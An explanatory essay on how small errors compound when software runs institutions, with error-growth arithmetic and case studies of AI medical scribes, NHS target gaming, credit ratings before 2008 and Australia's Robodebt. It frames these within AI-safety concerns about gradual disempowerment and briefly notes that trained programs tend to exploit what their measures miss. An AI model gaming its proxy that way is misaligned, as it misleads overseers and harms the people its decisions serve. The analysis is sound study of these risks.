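# How small errors compound when AI systems run markets, governments and media

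## How small errors add up, cancel out or grow

AI software now sets prices, checks benefit claims, ranks news and drafts official records. Each of these systems departs a little from what people want, and most of these errors are small enough to live with. Over time, some cancel out, some add up, and some grow because each round's output becomes the next round's input. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) did much to bring the worry that such errors could build up into AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Later writers developed this worry into accounts of catastrophe by accumulation and of "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of people's influence over their own institutions.

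In many American clinics, an AI scribe now listens to the visit and drafts much of the medical note, and the price of the visit depends on that note. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 doctors at the University of California San Francisco who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, over about 1.2 million visits. The adopters billed an extra 0.04 relative value units per visit (the unit in which American insurers price medical work), or about $1.30. Insurers did not deny their claims more often.

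Nobody knows how much of that $1.30 is error. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy doctors often leave long-standing conditions out of their notes, so a more complete note may be more accurate. The GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, lists few independent studies of accuracy and warns that some tools keep no recording to check the note against. If some of the extra money is unearned, the amount on a single visit is too small for a patient to notice or an insurer to dispute.

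### The basic terms

An *AI-mediated institution* is an organisation, market or medium in which software makes or shapes decisions that people once made case by case. A clinic with an AI scribe is one example. *Misalignment* is a gap between what a system pursues or produces and what the people it serves want. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that if every bad outcome counts as proof of misalignment, the term becomes a catch-all for failure that nobody can test. Measuring misalignment therefore requires stating the system's purpose first. This is fairly easy for billing, where the code should match the care given, but much harder for a news feed.

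Misalignment often enters through a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Social media companies, for example, train their ranking systems to predict clicks, views and viewing time, which they treat as signs of what people value. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that these signals mostly record fast, emotional reactions and so miss what people would want on reflection. Optimizing for a proxy also makes it less reliable. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open scholarship). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reprints Goodhart's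 own version, which was about statistical regularities that break down once somebody uses them for control.

In a *feedback loop*, a system's output changes the input it receives later. For example, a feed influences what people click by changing what they see, and those clicks train the next version of the feed. Feedback loops can shrink errors as well as enlarge them. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simulated a recommender that initially underestimated one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bias disappeared as the program logged that group's actual clicks.

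*Drift* is a lasting movement of an institution's results away from its purpose, through steps that are each too small to raise an alarm. *Correction* is anything that pushes the results back, such as an appeal, an audit, a competitor, a court or an election. Correction can be accurate and still reach few cases. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of hospital, insurance and technology leaders, gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. When these plans refuse to approve a treatment in advance, 12% of the refusals are appealed, and 82% of those appeals succeed. Out of every hundred refusals, about ten are overturned and 88 are never contested. Some of the 88 were surely right, but we can't tell how many from the appeals.

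### Random and systematic error

Picture a process of 100 steps, each of them off by 1%. If every error is as likely to be high as low, and independent of the others, the errors partly cancel. It is their squares that add, so the typical distance from the right answer after 100 steps is √100 × 1%, or 10%. If the errors all lean the same way, they add up to 100%. (Where each step multiplies the result of the last one, the total is worse still: 1.01 to the power of 100 is a rise of about 170%.)

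The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines *random error* as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next. It defines *systematic error* as the part that stays constant or varies predictably, and adds that it can be corrected for once it is known. Systematic error is hard to detect because repeating a measurement does not expose it. *Types of Measurement Error*, a US government guide to diet surveys from the Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, explains that repeating a questionnaire reduces random error but not systematic error.

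Most real processes contain both random error and a consistent lean in one direction. Suppose each step has a random error of 1% and a lean of 0.2%. Anyone who inspects single steps will see only the random error. After 25 steps, the two have contributed 5% each. After 100 steps, the lean has contributed 20% and the random error 10%. After 400 steps, the lean has reached 80% and the random error 20%. This matters more with software, partly because a thousand copies of one program tend to make the same mistake, whereas a thousand clerks make mistakes in many directions. The difference is one of degree, since clerks share prejudices and rulebooks too.

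### Loop gain

In the sums above every error stays where it fell. In an institution, something usually happens to it between one round and the next. People catch part of it, or the next round builds on it. One line of arithmetic covers these cases:

next error = g × present error + b

Here b is the new error that each round adds, and g is the *loop gain*, the share of one round's error that remains in the next round after amplification and correction. If g is 0, no error carries over to the next round. If g is 1, all of it does. If g is above 1, the error grows even without new error. With b at 1% and no error at the start, the results are as follows.

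| Loop gain g | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | settles at 2% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 9.9% | settles at 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | grows steadily |
| 1.05 | 12.6% | 209% | grows ever faster |

When the gain g is below 1, the error settles at b/(1 − g), which can still be large. At g = 0.99, it would settle at 100%. The early rounds also give little warning of how large the error will become. After ten rounds, the errors for gains of 0.9, 1 and 1.05 are still similar, but after fifty, the largest is 21 times the smallest.

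Once g is above 0.5, the result depends more on g than on b. Below that, a given percentage cut in b lowers the settled level more than the same cut in g. Halving b always halves the error, so at g = 1.05 it brings the fifty-round figure down from 209% to 105%. Cutting g by a tenth, to 0.945, brings it down to 17%. If the loop amplifies the standing error by 5% a round, someone can achieve that cut by removing a tenth of the error each round, since 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945. A system ten times as accurate, with b at 0.1%, still ends at 21% if nobody corrects it. In a loop that amplifies errors, modest but regular correction can therefore reduce error more than a large gain in accuracy.

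Random errors also compound when g is above 1. At g = 1.05, independent random errors of 1% produce a spread of about 36% after fifty rounds, compared with 7% at g = 1, because the loop enlarges early errors before later ones can cancel them.

The theory of performative prediction, which deals with models whose use changes the data they later learn from, has similar results. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) shows that repeated retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough when the model changes. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves that a sharp threshold exists in a related problem, where a forecast gives a set of possible answers that should contain the truth at a chosen rate, say, nine times in ten. The threshold is set in terms of L, which measures how strongly the data shift when the forecasting rule shifts. For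 a bank, L depends on how much a loan changes a borrower's chance of default and on how many applicants score close to the cut-off. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the chosen rate in every such setting and still rule out any answers. Below 1 a method can, but it needs more data by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − L)², which is four times as much at 0.5 and a hundred times as much at 0.9. L is not the loop gain, and it is the data needed that grows as L nears 1, not the error, but in both cases the growth is steep well before the threshold.

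### Repetition, accumulation and errors that feed on themselves

People often confuse three situations that need different remedies. Großmann similarly distinguishes between repeated exposure, amplification and change over time to explain why rare failures can still matter.

*One error repeated at scale* is large only because of volume, and fixing the software stops it. If an AI scribe overbills by $1.30 a visit, a million visits cost an extra $1.3 million, but the error per visit doesn't grow. The totals can be large. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, reported a Blue Cross Blue Shield study that put the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025, though this figure comes from insurers, who are in a dispute with hospitals.

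*Errors accumulate* when each round starts from the last one's result and nobody removes the earlier errors, so that g is 1. For example, a patient's list of diagnoses might gain a doubtful entry at every visit, with no one ever deleting any. Fixing the software stops the list from gaining more doubtful entries, but the old ones remain until somebody goes back through the records.

Errors *grow* when each one makes the next larger. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a simple example. Each day, a program sends one police officer to one of two districts, choosing at random in proportion to the crimes already on file for each. The officer can record crime only in the district visited. In the example, a visit has a 10% chance of turning up a crime in the first district and an 11% chance in the second. If patrols were proportional to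 crime, the first district would get about 48% of them. But more patrols produce more records, which bring more patrols, and in the long run the program sends the officer only to the second district. The distortion comes entirely from where the officer was able to look, since every record in the file is true.

Ensign and colleagues then added crimes that residents report, which enter the data wherever the officer is. If these reports carry a tenth of the weight in the data, the formula in the paper gives the first district about 38% of the patrols. At half the weight, it gives 46%. This is a mathematical model of policing with one officer and no data except crime counts, but it shows that a little information from outside the loop can weaken it a great deal, though some distortion remains.

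### What the model leaves out

This simple model holds g and b constant, but institutions are more complicated. Many decisions depend on a cut-off, where a tiny change in a score flips the answer from yes to no. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which retraining with such a jump never settles, and the model alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. Pagan and colleagues note that a reinforcing loop is certain to grow without limit only in a linear system, and that saturation, where the loop reaches a ceiling, can stabilise it. One would expect saturation in the case of the 209% in the table, since a clinic cannot bill more than all of its visits at the top rate.

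Delay can also stop a correction from working. A correction strong enough to cancel an error completely will remove it in one round if it arrives on time. If it responds to the previous round's error instead, it overshoots, and the result swings above and below the target indefinitely. Medical billing has this kind of lag. According to PHTI, claims data do not yet show the full effect of AI scribes, and some insurers have already begun to cut payments across the board.

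Those cuts can change the error from a possible overpayment of clinics that use scribes to an underpayment of clinics that do not. PHTI describes the clinics without scribes as disproportionately small, rural and independent. An average over all clinics could look normal while this happened.

Finally, people notice and react. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces this idea back almost a century, to work on economic forecasts. Some reactions are corrections. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began to lower many high-level claims by one level unless the notes clearly supported them. Other reactions add to the pressure. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to respond to higher codes with lower basic rates, which would give doctors without a scribe a new reason to get one. Doctors and state regulators have also pushed back, and several insurers have paused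 or withdrawn their cuts. Each of these reactions changes g, so an estimate from past rounds may not hold for the next one.

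## Drift before AI: English hospital targets and American credit ratings

Institutions drifted away from their purposes long before anyone used AI to run them. The sociologist Robert Merton called one common form of this drift the "displacement of goals" in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. An office makes rules as a means to some end, then trains its staff to follow them and promotes those who do. In time, the staff come to treat the rules as the end. In Merton's account, this can happen even when the staff are honest and conscientious.

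Campbell's law, described by the psychologist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, holds that the more people base decisions on a social statistic, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. The part about corrupting the statistic is close to Goodhart's law, but Campbell's law also covers damage to the work itself. A hospital with a waiting-time target might misreport its waits, and might also start treating patients in the wrong order.

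English hospitals and American credit rating agencies came under this kind of pressure in the 2000s, with no AI involved. The hospital targets did a lot of good as well as harm, and the ratings helped cause a financial crisis.

### How hospitals met their targets

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge, but in 2000 an English patient could wait 18 months for a planned operation. The government set a maximum wait and cut it to 12 months in 2003, six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics paper *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Accident and emergency (A&E) departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours, a target the government later lowered to 95%, as NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency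 Departments* explains.

From 2001 the Department of Health gave each trust, the local body that runs a hospital or ambulance service, a single published star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production planning.

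Waiting time is a sensible proxy for good care. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* summarises a study of more than five million patients in England. The study linked delays of six to eight hours before admission to one extra death for every 82 patients delayed, but it was observational, so it can't prove that the delays caused the deaths.

Reported performance improved quickly. In 1999–2000, some ambulance trusts reached only 40% of life-threatening calls in time, but by 2003 the worst reached nearly 70%. In A&E, the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

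Part of this improvement existed only in the records. When staff record ambulance response times honestly, the number of calls falls fairly smoothly with each extra minute. Some trusts' records instead had a spike at eight minutes. Bevan and Hood take this as a strong sign that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to just under eight. Inspectors found "corrected" times of this kind in a third of ambulance trusts. The definitions were also loose. Some trusts classed fewer than 10% of their emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50%, and the rules were vague about when the clock started.

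In other cases the recorded times were accurate, but hospitals achieved them in ways that left other patients worse off. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside A&E until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other people needed. Some cancelled operations and brought in extra staff during the period that counted towards the target. Patients had to get a bed within 12 hours of emergency admission, so hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. In the worst example, an eye clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

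Patient surveys give some idea of how much of the improvement in A&E was real. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they got through in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. By patients' account, A&E became faster but never reached the level hospitals reported.

Comparison between trusts created the feedback loop. A trust that reported its true times looked worse than one that adjusted them, and its managers bore the consequences. Bevan and Hood expected honest managers to learn this and start adjusting their figures too, so each round of false figures would put more pressure on the managers who were still honest. They could not measure how fast this happened. In the studies they reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target.

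There was little to counteract this. Much of the data came from the trusts themselves, and nobody audited it systematically. Ministers who wanted good news had little reason to check it. When the National Audit Office checked, it found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or more. Five of the nine cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

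### Whether the targets worked anyway

Judging whether the targets left patients better or worse off overall requires a comparison with what would have happened without them, which a list of abuses does not provide. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland make that comparison possible. In 1999 the UK handed control of their health services to new governments there, and none of them copied the English system.

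In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) measured how waits changed in England and subtracted the change in Scotland over the same years, to remove anything that affected both countries equally. The share of patients waiting more than six months fell by six to nine percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data source. This gap shrank but remained after they adjusted for differences in health spending.

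The same team later looked for harm caused by the targets. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days. At the 90th percentile, where nine patients in ten had shorter waits, the cut was 55 days. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, so hospitals did not shorten waits by treating fewer people. The team found no effect on emergency admissions or lengths of stay, and death rates did not get worse. Hospitals did take some patients off their lists, temporarily or for good, but the team found no sign that this harmed them. The patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer.

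That study measured harm mainly by deaths and complications, so it would not have counted the patients who went blind at the eye clinic. It is still good evidence that the targets did not make hospital care worse on the whole. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales and also found that the English system shortened waits. The two systems differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that missed their targets.

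The evidence on A&E is more surprising because the four-hour target both distorted care and benefited patients. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the target shortened visits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and led doctors to treat more intensively and admit more people. Deaths among these patients fell by 14%. Their death rate over a full year fell less, from 9% to 8.7%, according to *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary by the IFS, the research institute where two of the team worked. The summary estimates that the target led to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

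Gentler targets evidently did not always produce more honest statistics. Scotland guaranteed treatment within 12 months without the English threats and, according to its published figures, kept that guarantee. But those figures left out patients whom the health service had marked as unavailable, low priority or exceptional for some other reason. These patients made up 28% of the roughly 109,000 people waiting in December 2002. Propper and colleagues found that Scotland would have missed its target under English counting rules.

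### Mid Staffordshire

National averages can improve while one hospital goes badly wrong. *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Francis, 2010) examined the care that a trust in the English Midlands gave between January 2005 and March 2009. Patients lay in soiled sheets for long periods or fell with no staff nearby. About half of the patients and relatives who gave evidence in person described problems getting suitable food and drink.

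The inquiry found that managers gave the four-hour target high priority and that staff feared being sacked if they missed it. It heard persuasive evidence that this pressure led to attempts to fabricate records. But the target was only one cause. The trust also cut staff because it needed to save £10 million, and a later review found that it had already been short of nurses.

Warnings took a long time to have any effect. In April 2007 an independent hospital guide showed more deaths at the trust than expected, which the trust blamed on the way it coded its records. That October the health regulator rated the trust "good to fair", and in February 2008 another regulator promoted it to foundation status, a sign of confidence that gave it more independence. The health regulator began a full investigation only in April 2008 and reported in March 2009, almost two years after the guide came out.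 Meanwhile, similar complaints kept arriving. Managers answered them with action plans that they did not carry out, and the board did not see what was in the complaints.

The correction came from sources that the target system did not use: death statistics from outside the trust, a campaign by a bereaved daughter and other families, and investigators who visited the hospital. Francis concluded that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from the death statistics, but that they were ample reason to investigate.

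### How credit ratings came to overstate safety

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top down to "junk". Investors use it as a proxy for safety. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's, one of the two largest agencies, rated $4.7 trillion of securities built from American home loans. That figure comes from *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash.

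Investors had once paid for ratings, but from the 1970s the agencies charged the issuer, in this case usually the bank selling the securities. A bank that disliked one agency's provisional rating could take the deal to another, so an agency with stricter standards risked losing business. The top three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products of this kind, according to a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

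Regulations relied on the agencies' ratings, which gave buyers a reason to want a high rating whether or not they believed it. Many funds could buy only highly rated securities. Under a 2001 rule, an American bank needed about $4 of its own capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA mortgage securities. A bank could therefore lower its capital requirement by swapping loans for AAA securities made from similar loans.

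To make such a security, a bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells slices of the income, called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first and reach the top one only after wiping out all the others, so a pool of risky loans can support a safe top tranche. The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks gathered them from many pools into a new pool and sliced that too, creating a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. The FCIC's final report illustrates how the new pool could consist of the riskier leftovers of earlier deals and still have its own AAA tranche.

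The safety of the top tranche then depends mainly on how likely the bonds are to fail together. Suppose a pool holds 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of failing, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the bonds fail independently, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. Now suppose their chance of failing depends on house prices. If prices hold up, which happens nine times in ten, each bond has a 1% chance of failing. If prices fall, the chance is 41%. Each bond's overall chance of failing is still 5%, so on its own it looks as safe as before, but the top tranche now loses money about one time in ten.

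The agencies' models assumed something too close to the first of these cases because they drew largely on years of rising house prices, when borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance and few areas suffered at once. CDOs made the error worse. A low tranche is thin, perhaps covering only losses between 3% and 4% of its pool, so a modest fall in house prices can take it from untouched to worthless. A CDO holds similar tranches from different pools, so the same fall can make them worthless at the same time.

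Banks also built their deals around the models. They knew roughly how an agency would score a pool of loans and could adjust the pool until the AAA tranche was as large as the model allowed. Any safety beyond what the AAA rating required cost money and earned nothing. If a model looked at the average credit score of borrowers, for example, a bank could offset very weak borrowers with a few excellent ones. The model would then be less reliable than its past record suggested, because banks were now choosing loans with its weaknesses in mind.

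These pressures formed a loop with house prices. AAA ratings attracted buyers, whose money paid for more lending on easier terms. Easier lending pushed prices up, and rising prices kept defaults low, which seemed to confirm the ratings. While this lasted, an agency could have checked its model against recent data and found little wrong.

### The downgrades

Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006. In *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, Weill (2010), a Moody's executive, told the FCIC that in early 2007 the agency still believed the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that documents published by a Senate investigation showed Moody's and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) had failed to act on earlier internal warnings about the mortgage market.

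The mass downgrades started in July 2007. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of that Senate investigation. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been AAA. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the FCIC's final report.

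A downgrade is a change of opinion, and most of these securities had not yet lost their holders any money. The FCIC also reported that by the end of 2009, only about 4% of the subprime tranches (those backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit) from 2005 to 2007 that were originally rated AAA were suffering losses or about to. But an AAA rating was supposed to mean that investors hardly had to think about default, and many had borrowed heavily on that understanding.

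When borrowers stopped paying, the agencies corrected their ratings all at once. Some investors were not allowed to hold securities below a certain grade, so the downgrades forced them to sell. Their sales drove prices down and hurt other holders. The market for subprime securities collapsed, fewer people could refinance, and the feedback loop that had kept defaults low began to raise them. If the agencies had lowered a few ratings each year from 2004, the same corrections would have done much less damage.

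Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. That weakened one source of demand for the AAA label. But as Insurance Journal noted the following year, the act did little about the agencies' conflict of interest, since issuers still paid for their own ratings.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The pressure to improve a proxy at the expense of the goal applies to AI almost unchanged. An ambulance dispatcher altered a time because a bad figure would hurt the trust, but a program whose training rewards a measure will tend to exploit whatever the measure leaves out, even if nobody intends it. The hospital evidence also suggests that the outcome depends a lot on how closely the proxy tracks the goal. Long waits harm patients, so even distorted efforts to shorten them saved lives. The AAA label drifted much further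 from safety, partly because buyers had come to value the label itself.

The ratings of thousands of separate securities rested on similar assumptions about house prices, so they went wrong together, even though the risk had looked well spread. Institutions that buy the same AI model also run this risk. The credit models were used only in finance, but a hospital, a bank and a newsroom can all use the same general-purpose language model.

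Human discretion both introduced errors and helped expose them. People falsified the ambulance times, but inspectors found no evidence of this in two-thirds of the trusts. In 2000 a London hospital, St George's, twice drew attention to its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and stopped performing them before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. Many staff at Mid Staffordshire raised concerns, though nobody acted on them. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes which found that inspectors rarely finish a visit without a useful tip-off from staff. Software can keep a fuller record than any clerk, which helps only if somebody reads it, but when it takes over the work, fewer people are in a position to notice problems and report them.

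Both cases moved slowly by the standards of software. Star ratings came out once a year and the credit boom took about five years to build, yet correction still came late. Fifty rounds of the 5% growth in the earlier table take fifty years if each round lasts a year, but less than two months if each lasts a day.

Bad habits also take effort to copy when people have to learn them. Each ambulance trust had to find its own way of improving its figures or hear about one from a neighbour, whereas a fault in widely used software reaches every user with the same update. Repairs spread just as easily, an advantage no hospital regulator had. One company can correct ten thousand copies overnight, while retraining ten thousand clerks takes years. But a better rating model would not have improved the securities that banks had already bought, and honest appointment lists could not restore the sight of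 the eye clinic's patients.

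## Automated welfare compliance in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, that used a faulty calculation to claim money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients. Software made the calculation, so changing one rule would have ended the problem. Lawyers, tribunal members and academics pointed out the fault, but the government kept the scheme going for more than four years.

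Robodebt and the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), a penalty system for jobseekers that began in 2018, followed rules that people had written rather than learning from data as modern AI does. But both took over decisions that officials had once made case by case. A consulting firm later used AI in a review of the TCF.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only a total from each employer, often for the whole tax year. When that total did not match what a recipient had reported, the recipient had to go online and explain. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or accepted the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. This account comes from the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme,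 as reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. The software treated the resulting average as the person's real income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit at the time. She correctly reports earning nothing while on Newstart. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the whole tax year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

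Under the income test that applied from July 2016, the first A$104 of earnings in a fortnight did not affect the benefit. Each dollar from A$104 to A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above that by 60 cents. Earnings of A$1,000 therefore reduced it by A$75 plus A$447.60, or A$522.60. The full rate for a single person without children was about A$529, so by this calculation she should have received about A$6 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the calculation produces a debt of about A$6,800, although she actually owes nothing.

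Robodebt's income averaging would have been right for someone who earned the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who examined the method for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The errors also tended to produce debts, because people usually claim benefits when they are earning least, and an average over the whole year overstates their income at those times.

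Before Robodebt, officials also compared benefit records with tax data. When the records didn't match, an officer looked into the case and could ask the employer for payslips before deciding whether there was a debt. Officers sometimes used averages too, but they completed only about 20,000 reviews a year, while Robodebt at its peak started about that many every week.

The scheme also shifted the onus of proof from the government to recipients, who had to show that they had not been overpaid, sometimes with payslips from five or more years earlier. The software treated a failure to reply as agreement. By November 2019 the government had claimed A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. The Federal Court put the number at about 433,000.

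### The checks that failed

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned that debts based on averages might not comply with the law. An early version of the proposal said the government would need to change the law, but the version that went to Cabinet in 2015 said it would not, and did not mention averaging. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told the department in draft advice that basing debts on averages was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

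People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that the government had to prove a debt and that an average could not do so. Other members reached the same conclusion. The government could have appealed, which might have led to a public ruling that settled the question for everyone. Instead it accepted the losses and kept using averages in other cases. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not learn from them. Only the government could see that it was repeatedly losing on the same point, which was a clear warning sign.

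Whiteford also warned about averaging in 2017. He recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on the scheme in April 2017. He criticised how the government communicated with recipients and the burden it put on them, but he did not decide whether averaging was lawful. Ministers and officials used his report to defend the scheme. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled his office.

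Ministers could have ended Robodebt at any time. Scott Morrison took the proposal to Cabinet in 2015 as social services minister and later became prime minister. The Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew of earlier advice that the law would have to change and did not ask why the advice was now different. Morrison rejected the finding. The Commission also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using recipients' personal information in the media to discourage criticism. The government had already counted savings from the scheme in its budgets, so stopping it would have left a gap. In her preface to the Commission's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes remarked on "how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal.

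### What stopped the scheme

The government could lose a case in the tribunal and keep the rule, but a public ruling from the Federal Court would have been much harder to ignore. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid took two cases to that court. The government wiped the first woman's debt, which left the court with little to decide. It conceded the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and on 27 November the court declared, with the consent of both sides, that her debt was not valid. Earlier that month, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone.

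In 2020 the Australian government settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaged income to zero, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The settlement was for A$112 million, and lawyers later challenged it because it did not account for evidence the Commission uncovered. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of this, an average of A$3,800 each.

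SBS News put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it is probably money the government had no right to claim. The figure leaves out much of the harm. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the Commission's verdict that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

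Robodebt caused harm without compounding, because the software repeated one error hundreds of thousands of times while the people who could have corrected it refused to. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the Commission's finding that taking people out of the process was "a key factor in the harm it did". An officer who worked through a hundred of these cases would probably have noticed how often payslips contradicted the average.

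### How the penalty system and the law came apart

The Targeted Compliance Framework went wrong more gradually. To keep their benefits, Australian jobseekers have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Those who miss a task without a valid reason can get a demerit. After five demerits in six months and two reviews of whether they can meet the requirements, they enter the "Penalty Zone". There, they lose one week's payment for the first missed task and two weeks' for the second. After the third, the payment stops, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again. Even the full benefit is below the poverty line.

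Until April 2022, the law required the government to apply these penalties to people in the Penalty Zone who had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then let officials decide whether to apply them, and required them to also consider whether a penalty was a suitable response. For example, they could decide against a penalty if a jobseeker missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

The software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that someone in the final stage had no reasonable excuse, without giving them that chance. Its code had not changed, but under this rule the program became unlawful on 8 April 2022. By July 2024 it had cancelled the payments of 964 people in this way.

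The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the system, had itself asked for the new wording. Its staff believed the change would only bring the law into line with existing practice. The policy team assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021 Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss this and other points. Within days DEWR assured the agency that its processes could stay the same, and the agency seems not to have pursued the matter.

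Testing did not expose the mistake either. DEWR tested the software against its own business rules, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not confirm that anyone had checked the software against the law. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter. DEWR then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations, and did not announce that it had stopped them.

This was one of several faults in the system. The dates below come from the Ombudsman's timeline.

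| What the software did wrong | Began | Found | Fixed or paused | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | July 2018 | April 2020 | August–September 2023 | 1,165, with the next fault |
| Did the same after a change of policy | After December 2020 | June 2021 | August–September 2023 | See above |
| Cancelled payments without the new discretion | April 2022 | September 2023 | July 2024 | 964 |
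| Kept people in the Penalty Zone after the removal of a demerit | With the 2023 fixes | February 2024 | April 2024 | 73 |
| Put people in the Penalty Zone before their assessment was complete | July 2018 | May 2024 | June 2024 | 88 |
| Gave people two days too few to get back in touch | Not stated | September 2024 | September 2024 | Not yet known in November 2024 |

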